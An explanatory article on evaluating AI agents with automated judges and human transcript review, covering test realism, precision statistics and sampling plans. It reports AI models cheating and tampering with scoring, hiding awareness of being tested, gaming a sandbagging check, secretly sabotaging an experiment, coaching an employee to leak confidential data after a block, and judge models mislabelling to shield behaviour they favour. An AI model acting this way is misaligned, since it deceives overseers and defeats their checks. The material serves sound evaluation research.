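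Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that the artificial setting had not been masking much cheating. A modest difference could easily go undetected in fifty audits, and the judge still identified the more realistic tests about two times in three. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model known for cheating, cheated slightly more in the realistic version, though the uncertainty was large.

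Real materials helped much less when the task itself was suspicious. In a scenario where the target model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with the library. Rewriting the seed instruction alone raised it to 15.0%, and using the library as well raised it only to 19.3%.

Real conversations can look like tests too. When the judge compared real transcripts with each other, it tended to pick harmful chats as the tests and ordinary coding sessions as real. A low win rate can therefore result from an unusual subject as well as a badly built scenario. The result also depends on which real transcripts the evaluator uses. Kissane and colleagues had only 25 to 30 in each set, and one set contained only the first author's coding sessions.

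### Easy to score and easy to recognise

Following the advice on writing scenarios may make a test easier for the target model to recognise. A refund agent with three tools, one exact limit and a customer who makes one false claim is easy to score, but it also looks like a test. A $100 limit followed by a $140 request is an obvious clue, although none of these studies measured whether precise boundaries make a scenario easier to recognise.

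Much of this conflict is avoidable, because a test can set exact boundaries within a messy, realistic environment. In Kissane and colleagues' scenarios, the rule against changing the tests is just as clear in a large real codebase as in a small invented one, and a program could check whether the model followed it by comparing the files before and after. The shop could fill its test database with years of realistic orders, copy the style of real customers' messages and put the $140 request among dozens of routine ones.

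The extra material makes the transcripts slower to read, and the target model may overlook the choice being tested, as some models did in Petri 2.0. The evaluator also pays for the routine requests, which provide little evidence about the rule. This is usually worth the money when testing for a rare but serious behaviour, but the tidy scenario may be good enough for a quick check on whether a new version of the agent still follows the refund policy.

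### Models that side with their grader

Another problem, which researchers call reward-seeking, remains even when test scenarios are realistic. During reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model learns to do what people want, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, both kinds of model act the same way, so an ordinary test can't tell them apart.

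Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

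The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise that as a test and choose the answer that looks best. The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
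|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version of the model looks very honest in the third column and very dishonest in the second, although only its beliefs about other parties' preferences had changed. An evaluator who saw only the 9% figure could have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless coding choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the preference changed comparatively little, so the later versions weren't simply more obedient to any document. The method also gave the right answer on models that the researchers had trained to please a particular authority.

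The study shows that a high score on an alignment test can depend on what the model believes about the grader. When it does, more tests of the same kind won't reveal how the model behaves when nobody is grading. The study doesn't show how strongly the released o3, or any current model, seeks reward. The strength of the trend also varied between tasks, and the honesty result comes from only one task. Repeating the experiment requires permission to train the model, which most outside evaluators don't have.

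### What people found in the Mythos Preview transcripts

Human readers can help when a low test score could have several explanations. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a check for sandbagging in tests of dangerous capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or poor effort, and for anything else that looked concerning. A researcher then reviewed the 20 transcripts, or parts of transcripts, that scored above a low threshold.

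| What the researcher found | Number |
|---|---|
| The model refused on ethical grounds, usually after already submitting a good answer | 6 |
| It turned down a chance to cheat and submitted a worse-scoring answer | 4 |
| It kept to its original instructions despite pressure to go beyond them | 4 |
| It cheated or tampered with the scoring | 4 |
| The grader had seen only part of a long transcript and misread it or lacked the outcome | 2 |
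| Possible sandbagging | 1 |

(The numbers add up to 21, so Anthropic may have counted one transcript twice.)

In four of the flagged transcripts, the model had accepted a lower score, sometimes zero, because it could only have scored higher unfairly, which is close to the opposite of misconduct. A count of flagged transcripts would have grouped these with the four in which it did cheat. Splitting long transcripts into parts also misled the grader, but a person could correct those errors by reading the full record.

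A rate of one in 1,000 would not have conveyed the details of the possible sandbagging case. The model had gained access to the correct answers without permission. It considered submitting a nearly perfect result but chose a worse one, still unfair, because perfection might look suspicious. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a central example of sandbagging, since the model's stated aim was to avoid looking like a cheat, and it hadn't tried to appear less capable. But Anthropic found the behaviour concerning and hadn't seen it in similar tests of earlier Claude models.

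People were just as useful in Souly and colleagues' sabotage tests, where a judge flagged a small share of transcripts. People reviewed some of the flagged transcripts and found that all of those were false alarms, mostly because the target model had given a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice. Neither review shows how many real cases the judge missed, because in both, people read only the transcripts it had flagged.

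### What a reader cannot see

A person reading a transcript sees the same text as the judge, so neither can detect a model's awareness of being tested if the model doesn't put it into words. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary language. Its descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the target model's turns in the automated audit and were ambiguous in another 9.4%. In most of the turns that showed signs of awareness, the target model had written nothing about a test.

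In one scenario, the model was a credit union's assistant, and a customer's remarks about adding a beneficiary hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model gently offered crisis-line details, and in its visible reasoning it treated the customer as someone who might be in distress. The verbaliser's descriptions of the model's internal activity included "This is an AI safety test scenario", which someone reading only the reply and visible reasoning would have had no reason to suspect.

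The verbaliser's output can include made-up details, and its results agreed only weakly with those of a separate probe. But it reported unspoken awareness of being tested in only about 0.3% of turns from real coding sessions inside Anthropic, so it doesn't report such awareness everywhere. Those sessions were less dramatic than the audit's scenarios, and more unusual real work might have produced more false positives.

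Anthropic then tested whether the awareness mattered by suppressing the internal patterns associated with it in an early version of the model. Misbehaviour in the audit rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and the overall rate of misbehaviour stayed below that of an unmodified Claude Opus 4.6. The ordinary audit had therefore probably made this version look somewhat, but not drastically, safer than it was.

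Other experiments have found effects of different sizes. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models acted covertly. They also cite work by Knecht and colleagues in which similar edits had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. The effect probably differs between models and behaviours, so a developer would need to repeat the suppression experiment for each new model. Outside evaluators can't do this from transcripts alone, because it requires access to the model's internals.

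## Planning the human review

Reading transcripts is the main way to discover that a judge has been scoring the wrong thing, though it can't reveal thoughts that the target model never wrote down. Few teams can read more than a small fraction of their transcripts. A team that reads only the ones the judge flagged can count the false alarms but can't learn what the judge missed, as in Anthropic's check on Mythos Preview.

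Suppose the online shop tests its refund agent in 100,000 simulated conversations, and a judge looks for replies that mislead the customer. The shop's reviewers have 40 hours in total and need ten minutes per transcript, so they can read 240.

### Which transcripts to read

Reading flagged transcripts shows how often the judge's flags are correct and what causes the false alarms. If most false alarms have the same cause, such as a refund in another currency, adding a line to the rubric may remove them. Reviewers who start with the highest scores find the worst cases soonest, but the judge is probably right more often about those than about the rest. To estimate precision, the share of flags that are correct, the shop therefore needs to review a random sample of all the flags.

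A random sample of unflagged transcripts can expose problems nobody asked the judge to look for. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic pass/fail gate failed none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Across the project, reviewers found baskets containing items no customer had ordered, and orders the agent wouldn't place even after the customer had confirmed them.

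The judge had recorded many of these problems. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them concerned order confirmation or the contents of the basket. Its rubric had no category for either, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the judge's scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a hard-coded rule. This is one company's badly connected system, so it is weak evidence about how well AI judges detect errors in general. But nobody could have found the fault by reading flagged transcripts, because the gate flagged none. The usual correction for a judge's mistakes couldn't have helped either, because it involves dividing by zero when nothing is flagged.

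Borderline transcripts, which score just above or below the threshold, show where the rubric is unclear. Which transcripts are borderline also depends on the choice of judge. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models that scored the severity of coding agents' work from 1 to 10, and found that some were systematically harsher than others. A lenient judge may give a 6 to the same behaviour that a harsh judge gives a 7.

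Judges can disagree because the rubric is unclear or because one of them is biased. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether a target model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers told the judges in the prompt that the developer would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave this way. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its calls, and GPT-5.5 in 11.1%. When the researchers said instead that the "compliant" label would have this effect, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 16.7%.

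Running Mythos Preview again would mostly have repeated the mistake, but comparing its labels with GPT-5.5's would have exposed the mistake. The transcripts concerned causes that Claude models tend to care about, so GPT-5.5 might do worse on transcripts about other causes. A team can also avoid telling the judge how it will use the labels.

People should also read the transcripts for which the judge gave no verdict. With a stricter rubric, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in only 6.7% of calls but no usable label in 75.6%, mostly because it declined to give one. A program that silently drops such cases would remove the ones the judge declined to label.

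The shop might divide its 240 transcripts like this:

| Group | Number to read | What the readers may find |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, chosen at random | 80 | The judge's precision and the causes of its false alarms |
| Unflagged, chosen at random | 100 | Common problems that the rubric leaves out, or a broken judge |
| Borderline scores | 30 | Cases that the boundary description should settle |
| Judges disagree, or no verdict | 30 | An ambiguous rubric, or a bias in one judge |

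This split is only a starting point. The shop should read more borderline cases after rewriting the rubric, and more unflagged cases before trusting a new judge.

The shop must keep the results for each group separate. Suppose there are 4,000 borderline conversations and 95,000 low-scoring ones. Readers find 6 misleading conversations in a sample of 200 borderline ones and none in a sample of 300 low-scoring ones. Pooling the samples gives a rate of 6 in 500, or 1.2%, and so an estimate of nearly 1,200 misleading conversations among all 99,000. The right estimate is 3% of the 4,000 borderline conversations, or 120, plus any among the low-scoring ones that the sample missed.

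### When to call in a domain expert

A general reviewer can compare a reply with the tool log. An expert should take over when the verdict depends on professional knowledge, such as whether a dose is safe. The same applies when reviewers agree about what the model wrote but disagree about whether a competent professional would accept it. If a single wrong verdict could lead to serious harm, an expert should also review the cases that a general reviewer wants to dismiss.

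A team that isn't sure whether its transcripts need expert review can have an expert rescore twenty of them, including some that the general reviewer passed, without seeing that reviewer's verdicts. If the expert changes many verdicts for reasons that can be stated in a sentence, the team can add those reasons to the rubric. If the reasons take years of training to apply, transcripts of that kind should go straight to experts.

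### Ninety real cases among 1,089 flags

Suppose the refund agent misleads the customer in 1 conversation in 1,000. The 100,000 conversations then contain 100 real cases and 99,900 harmless ones. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 90 of the real cases and 999 of the harmless ones, so

precision = 90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%.

This judge is right about 99% of conversations, yet it raises 11 false alarms for every real case because harmless conversations are so common. One remedy is to have a second judge rescore every conversation the first one flags, and to keep only the flags both agree on. If the second judge has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, a much smaller share of the remaining flags will be false alarms.

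| | One pass | Two independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 90 | 81 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 999 | 10 |
| Precision | 8% | 89% |
| Real cases missed | 10 | 19 |
| Time to read every flag | 182 hours | 15 hours |

The second pass also misses nine more cases. Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that the second judge wrongly flags only 1% of the conversations that the first wrongly flagged. Suppose the agent often writes "I've checked with the team" when it has only looked up the order. The shop considers this harmless, but the rubric doesn't mention it, so both judges may flag every such reply. If half of the 999 false alarms have causes that affect both judges, about 505 remain after the second pass, and precision is only 14%.

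The second judge helps more if it comes from another developer and has a differently worded prompt. It shouldn't see the first judge's verdict, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence.

Raising the base rate before the judge reads anything can be better still. A program could pick out the conversations in which the agent mentioned a manager but never called the manager tool. If there are 2,000 of these and they include all 100 real cases, the same judge flags 90 real cases and 19 harmless ones in a single pass. Its precision is then 83%, with no extra misses. But the judge never sees misleading replies about anything else, so the random sample has to cover the conversations the program left out.

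All of these figures depend on the false alarm rate, which is hard to measure when it is low. A rule-based checker in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of judges that look for faults in agents' work, raised no false alarms on the clean runs. At a fault rate of 5%, that would give it a precision of 100%. But the data were also consistent with a false alarm rate of nearly 4%, which would cut its precision to 49%. At the shop's fault rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be under 2%.

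### What finding nothing in 300 transcripts means

Suppose reviewers read 300 random unflagged conversations and find nothing wrong. If a share *p* of the unflagged conversations is misleading, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

Dividing 3 by the number of transcripts gives nearly the same answer.

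| Transcripts read, with no case found | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The judge left 98,911 conversations unflagged, so a limit of 1% allows for nearly 1,000 misleading ones among them, about ten times as many as the whole set contains in this example. The limit assumes that readers notice every misleading conversation. If they notice only 80%, the limit rises to about 1.25%.

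A random sample is therefore a poor way to find rare misses. The judge missed 10 real cases, and a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including any of them. Even if the judge had missed all 100, the sample would have included at least one only about 26% of the time. Random reading works well for common problems such as the ordering agent's, which a reader would probably have seen within the first few conversations. To find rare problems, a team needs to search where they are likely to occur, as the program that looks for missing manager calls does.

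### MagicSchool's 21 judges

Millions of teachers use MagicSchool's AI tools, which plan lessons, give feedback on writing and chat with students. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how the company repaired 21 automated judges that were overwhelming its analysts with false alarms. Each judge looks for one kind of fault, such as a factual error or a mishandled sign of distress. The judges score responses later, while a separate system alerts teachers to worrying messages in real time.

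Over six months, MagicSchool's judges flagged 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations, and a second judge did not confirm 94% of those flags. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate to confirm that the judge had changed and the product hadn't. Rereading a small, fixed set of transcripts after every change of judge would reveal this kind of fault quickly.

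The company made three changes:

- **Repeated judging.** Most of the judges now score a response up to three, four or five times, and flag it only if every run finds a fault. The runs stop at the first pass, so most responses need only one. Split verdicts go to a lower-priority list.
- **A model for each judge.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 suited most questions of tone and teaching, while GPT-5.4 was better at checks such as verifying mathematics.
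- **Softer rubrics.** Many judges now flag only faults that are unambiguous or that dominate the response. The old sycophancy rubric could flag three phrases of praise close together. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must crowd out the teaching.

Rohlfs and colleagues compared the old and new judges on 2,482 invented edge cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
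| Real faults among them | 24 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

People read all 88 flags in the later audit, but in the earlier one, fixed rules dismissed some flags, for instance where a judge's reasoning contradicted its verdict, and this may have hidden some real faults. But even if the old judges had caught all 43 of the faults that people later confirmed, their precision would have been only 1.1%, so the difference in audit methods probably explains little of the improvement. The company also chose its final settings using the same 2,482 cases, which is a larger concern because the new judges would probably do somewhat worse on fresh cases.

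The softer rubrics also changed what counts as a fault. The judge that looks for shallow answers flagged 54.7% of the cases before the change and 0.12% after it. This is an improvement only if teachers would agree that nearly all of those answers were deep enough.

Repeated judging seems to have helped less than the rubrics. In an early trial with three of the judges, using three runs instead of one cut the number of flags by only about 40%. If the false alarms had been independent from run to run, nearly all would have disappeared, so the judges must often have repeated the same mistakes. In the refund example, removing 40% of the false alarms and no real cases would raise precision from 8% to just 13%. Requiring five flags out of five can also miss real cases. If each run independently caught 90% of them, only 59% would be flagged in all five.

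### Did the new judges miss anything severe?

Rohlfs and colleagues built a set of 570 invented severe failures to check that the judges could still catch serious problems. The new judges flagged every one. The old judges missed some, and the worst caught only 73.3% of its cases.

A perfect score on this set is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because each judge was tested on only 12 to 79 cases. The true capture rate could be as low as 73.5% for a judge that caught 12 out of 12, and as low as 95.4% for one that caught 79 out of 79. The team also dropped borderline cases and cases where people and AI judges disagreed, which would have removed many of the severe failures that AI judges tend to miss. It also used the set to choose the settings, since the company would deploy judges in the most critical group only if they flagged all of their cases.

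The result supports a narrower claim, that the judges still flag obvious failures of these kinds. Rohlfs and colleagues warn against reading it as an estimate of how many real failures the judges catch. The set has also helped the team reject bad rubrics. They rejected one proposed safety rubric because it passed a reply that answered a student's academic question but ignored the student's remark that everything was falling apart.

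Reviewers would get better evidence by reading transcripts that the new judges didn't flag. If they read 300, chosen at random from real use, and found no severe failures, the rate of severe failures among such transcripts would probably be below 1%. Analysts could also read the transcripts on which the judges' runs disagreed, since those are the most likely to contain a real failure that one lenient run passed.

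MagicSchool accepted a risk of missed cases because analysts' attention was scarce and other safeguards protected students directly. Rohlfs and colleagues say that the unanimity rule would be wrong for front-line moderation. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes the opposite priority. The company's software searches code for leaked credentials such as passwords, and wrongly dismissing a real one can do more harm than asking a developer to check an extra alert.

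### How teams divide the work

Lynch and colleagues looked for problems themselves and used an automated judge to count them. They thought of situations in which an agent's failure would do harm, wrote them up as scenarios, ran them with Petri and read the transcripts. When a transcript contained convincing evidence of bad behaviour, they ran its scenario 20 times on each model, and GPT-5.5 sorted the results into categories.

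In one scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory objects to an experiment it has been told to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Ten of the other models never interfered secretly in their 20 runs, but the true rate for any one of them could still be as high as about 14%. The researchers had also refined the scenarios against particular models, so they warn against using the rates to rank models.

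Another scenario shows why the reading mattered. Claude Opus 4.5, working as an assistant in a fictional version of Anthropic, believed that the company had published a misleading safety result. After the system blocked its email to outside auditors, it gave a nervous employee the evidence, told her which outside channels she could use and helped her write a post. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable judge for this behaviour, because each of its many steps looked reasonable. Their judge counted only runs in which the model itself disclosed confidential information. Opus 4.5 scored 0 out of 20, partly because they had revised the scenario by then. Someone who saw only that score would not have known that the model had coached an employee to disclose the information.

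The researchers also discovered, by reading ordinary audit transcripts, that judges mislabel transcripts to protect behaviour they approve of. The researchers then designed the experiment to measure this.

Development teams with fewer resources often plan human review around what is convenient. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. The developers drafted scoring criteria from general advice, found them too generic and held three workshops in which teaching experts revised them. The experts then tried rating the chatbot's conversations. They had to read each one in full, decide which criteria applied, give a score and justify it, and the team soon found this too tedious to continue.

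The developers took over the rating, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how the experts would apply the criteria. They also used an AI judge to compare their chatbot with another model, and adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings were closer to the human ones. The experts therefore mainly set the standard. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, as long as someone keeps checking whether the developers and the judge still apply the standard as the experts would. The workshops weren't an ideal way to set the standard, because some experts found it hard to remember that they were assessing the criteria and not the chatbot, and the experts couldn't change a criterion and immediately see how the judge's scores changed.

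Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, turns a similar division of labour into a general proposal. Experts write the difficult situations, scoring guidelines and audit rules in advance, and machines then run the tests as often as needed. People review only the cases that the system refers to them. Bousetouane calculates the number of runs after which this becomes cheaper than having a person review every run:

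*N* = cost of preparation / (human cost per run − machine cost per run − share referred × cost of each referral).

If preparation takes 100 hours, a person needs half an hour to review a run, machine time is negligible and the system refers 10% of runs to a person, the break-even point is 100 / (0.5 − 0.05), or about 222 runs. This doesn't include time spent reviewing runs that the system didn't refer. Reviewing a random 5% of those raises the break-even point only to about 234, so the extra time is a poor reason to skip this check.

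The most convincing results in *Human-on-the-Bridge* come from rules that a program can check. In one test, a financial agent was supposed to call a logging tool after every substantive discussion, but it did so 10 times instead of 40. The judge models' scores are less convincing. Smaller judge models tended to give higher scores. Bousetouane, who is affiliated with the project that makes the testing software, hasn't yet compared the scores with experts' scores or tested how much the experts' material contributes. Rules written in advance would probably have missed the case of the coached employee.

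### Tired readers and borrowed verdicts

Human review adds little if the reviewers simply approve the machine's verdict. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers, who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked alone, and others first saw an AI model's suggested labels. In the main experiment, the labels that most unaided workers chose overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. Among workers who saw its suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

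The suggestions didn't save time, although the workers who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how useful they were. The suggestions did make people more confident, and they made the model look much better than it was. GPT-4's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. A team that checks its judge in this way would partly be measuring how well the judge agrees with its own suggestions.

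The study didn't test experts or people checking a refund log, who may be harder to sway than crowd workers on a subjective task. But hiding the judge's score until the reader has recorded a verdict takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to risk swaying the reader. The reader can look at the judge's reasoning afterwards and note any change of mind separately. Mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts also helps, since a reader who knows that every transcript was flagged already knows the judge's verdict.

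The evidence on fatigue is thinner. One expert in Szymanski and colleagues' study wrote sample conversations for the chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes at a time, and managed only two or three conversations before they became repetitive. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) cites earlier research linking responsible AI work, such as bias audits and harm assessments, to emotional strain and burnout. Bousetouane cites a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris, which found that people who passively monitor an automated system become less aware of what is happening and less able to step in. None of this research measures how quickly a person's accuracy falls while reading AI transcripts, so a team can't use it to decide how long a session should be.

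A team can measure how long its readers stay attentive by planting transcripts with known problems among the others. If readers find most of the planted cases in the first hour and few in the third, the sessions are too long. The planted cases need to be as subtle as real ones, or they will have the same weakness as MagicSchool's severe set. The team also needs more than a handful of them.

Better precision should help too. Before MagicSchool changed its judges, about one in 167 benchmark flags marked a real fault, so an analyst reading them would learn to expect false alarms. Since the change, nearly half have been real.

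Readers also raise false alarms, and they disagree with each other, as the software maintainers did. In a later round of the coffee-ordering study, one reviewer looked for problems and a second tried to refute each one. Of 147 suspected problems, 85 remained after this check. Using a second reader this way makes sense when the first has found something serious.

### How much do people need to read?

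Some people who run evaluations think that humans can't read everything and should only audit samples. Bousetouane argues that teams now have too many combinations of models, prompts and tools for anyone to review each run. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts for security incidents supports this.

Others think that no one should approve a release based on scores alone. Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude from the ordering agent that automated judging is a minimum check, which helps catch faults that return but can't replace human review. By extension, the people who decide on a release should have read transcripts themselves, or at least rely on colleagues who have.

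The uncertainty in an estimate from a random sample depends almost entirely on how many transcripts people read, not how many exist. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen transcripts and find no instance of a behaviour, its rate is probably below about 1%, whether the sample came from 100,000 transcripts or 481 million. Reviewers can therefore estimate how often a common behaviour occurs without reading more transcripts as the total grows.

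The same statistics make sampling a poor way to check for rare and severe behaviour. To show that something happens less than once in 10,000 conversations, people would have to read about 30,000 without finding a case, which would take 5,000 hours. Adding reviewers won't solve that, so the team has to use judges and code checks to search for the behaviour, test those tools on realistic examples, and limit the damage a missed case could do, for instance by requiring a manager to approve large refunds.

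Reading transcripts before a release can show how serious the failures are, which sampling to estimate a rate doesn't. A deception rate of 3% could mean that the refund agent is too optimistic about delivery dates, or that it invents managers' decisions. A shop might release an agent with the first problem but should certainly hold back one with the second. The judge's categories may not separate the two, and if the worrying behaviour is new, there may be no category for it.

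Reading transcripts can also mislead, because one vivid example can influence a manager more than a well-measured rate. A manager who reads only the worst transcripts may delay a fairly safe release, and one who reads 20 random transcripts and finds no problem may feel reassured although the problem could still affect 14% of conversations. Reading both kinds alongside the rates reduces that risk. It takes less than seven hours to read 20 of the worst and 20 random ones, which is little time for a decision that affects every customer.

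Sampling can provide the rates, while the people responsible for a release read enough transcripts to understand what the rates describe. They should agree in advance who will read, how many transcripts of each kind they will read, and what finding would delay the release. If they wait until the results arrive, they are likely to choose whatever answers let them keep the launch date.
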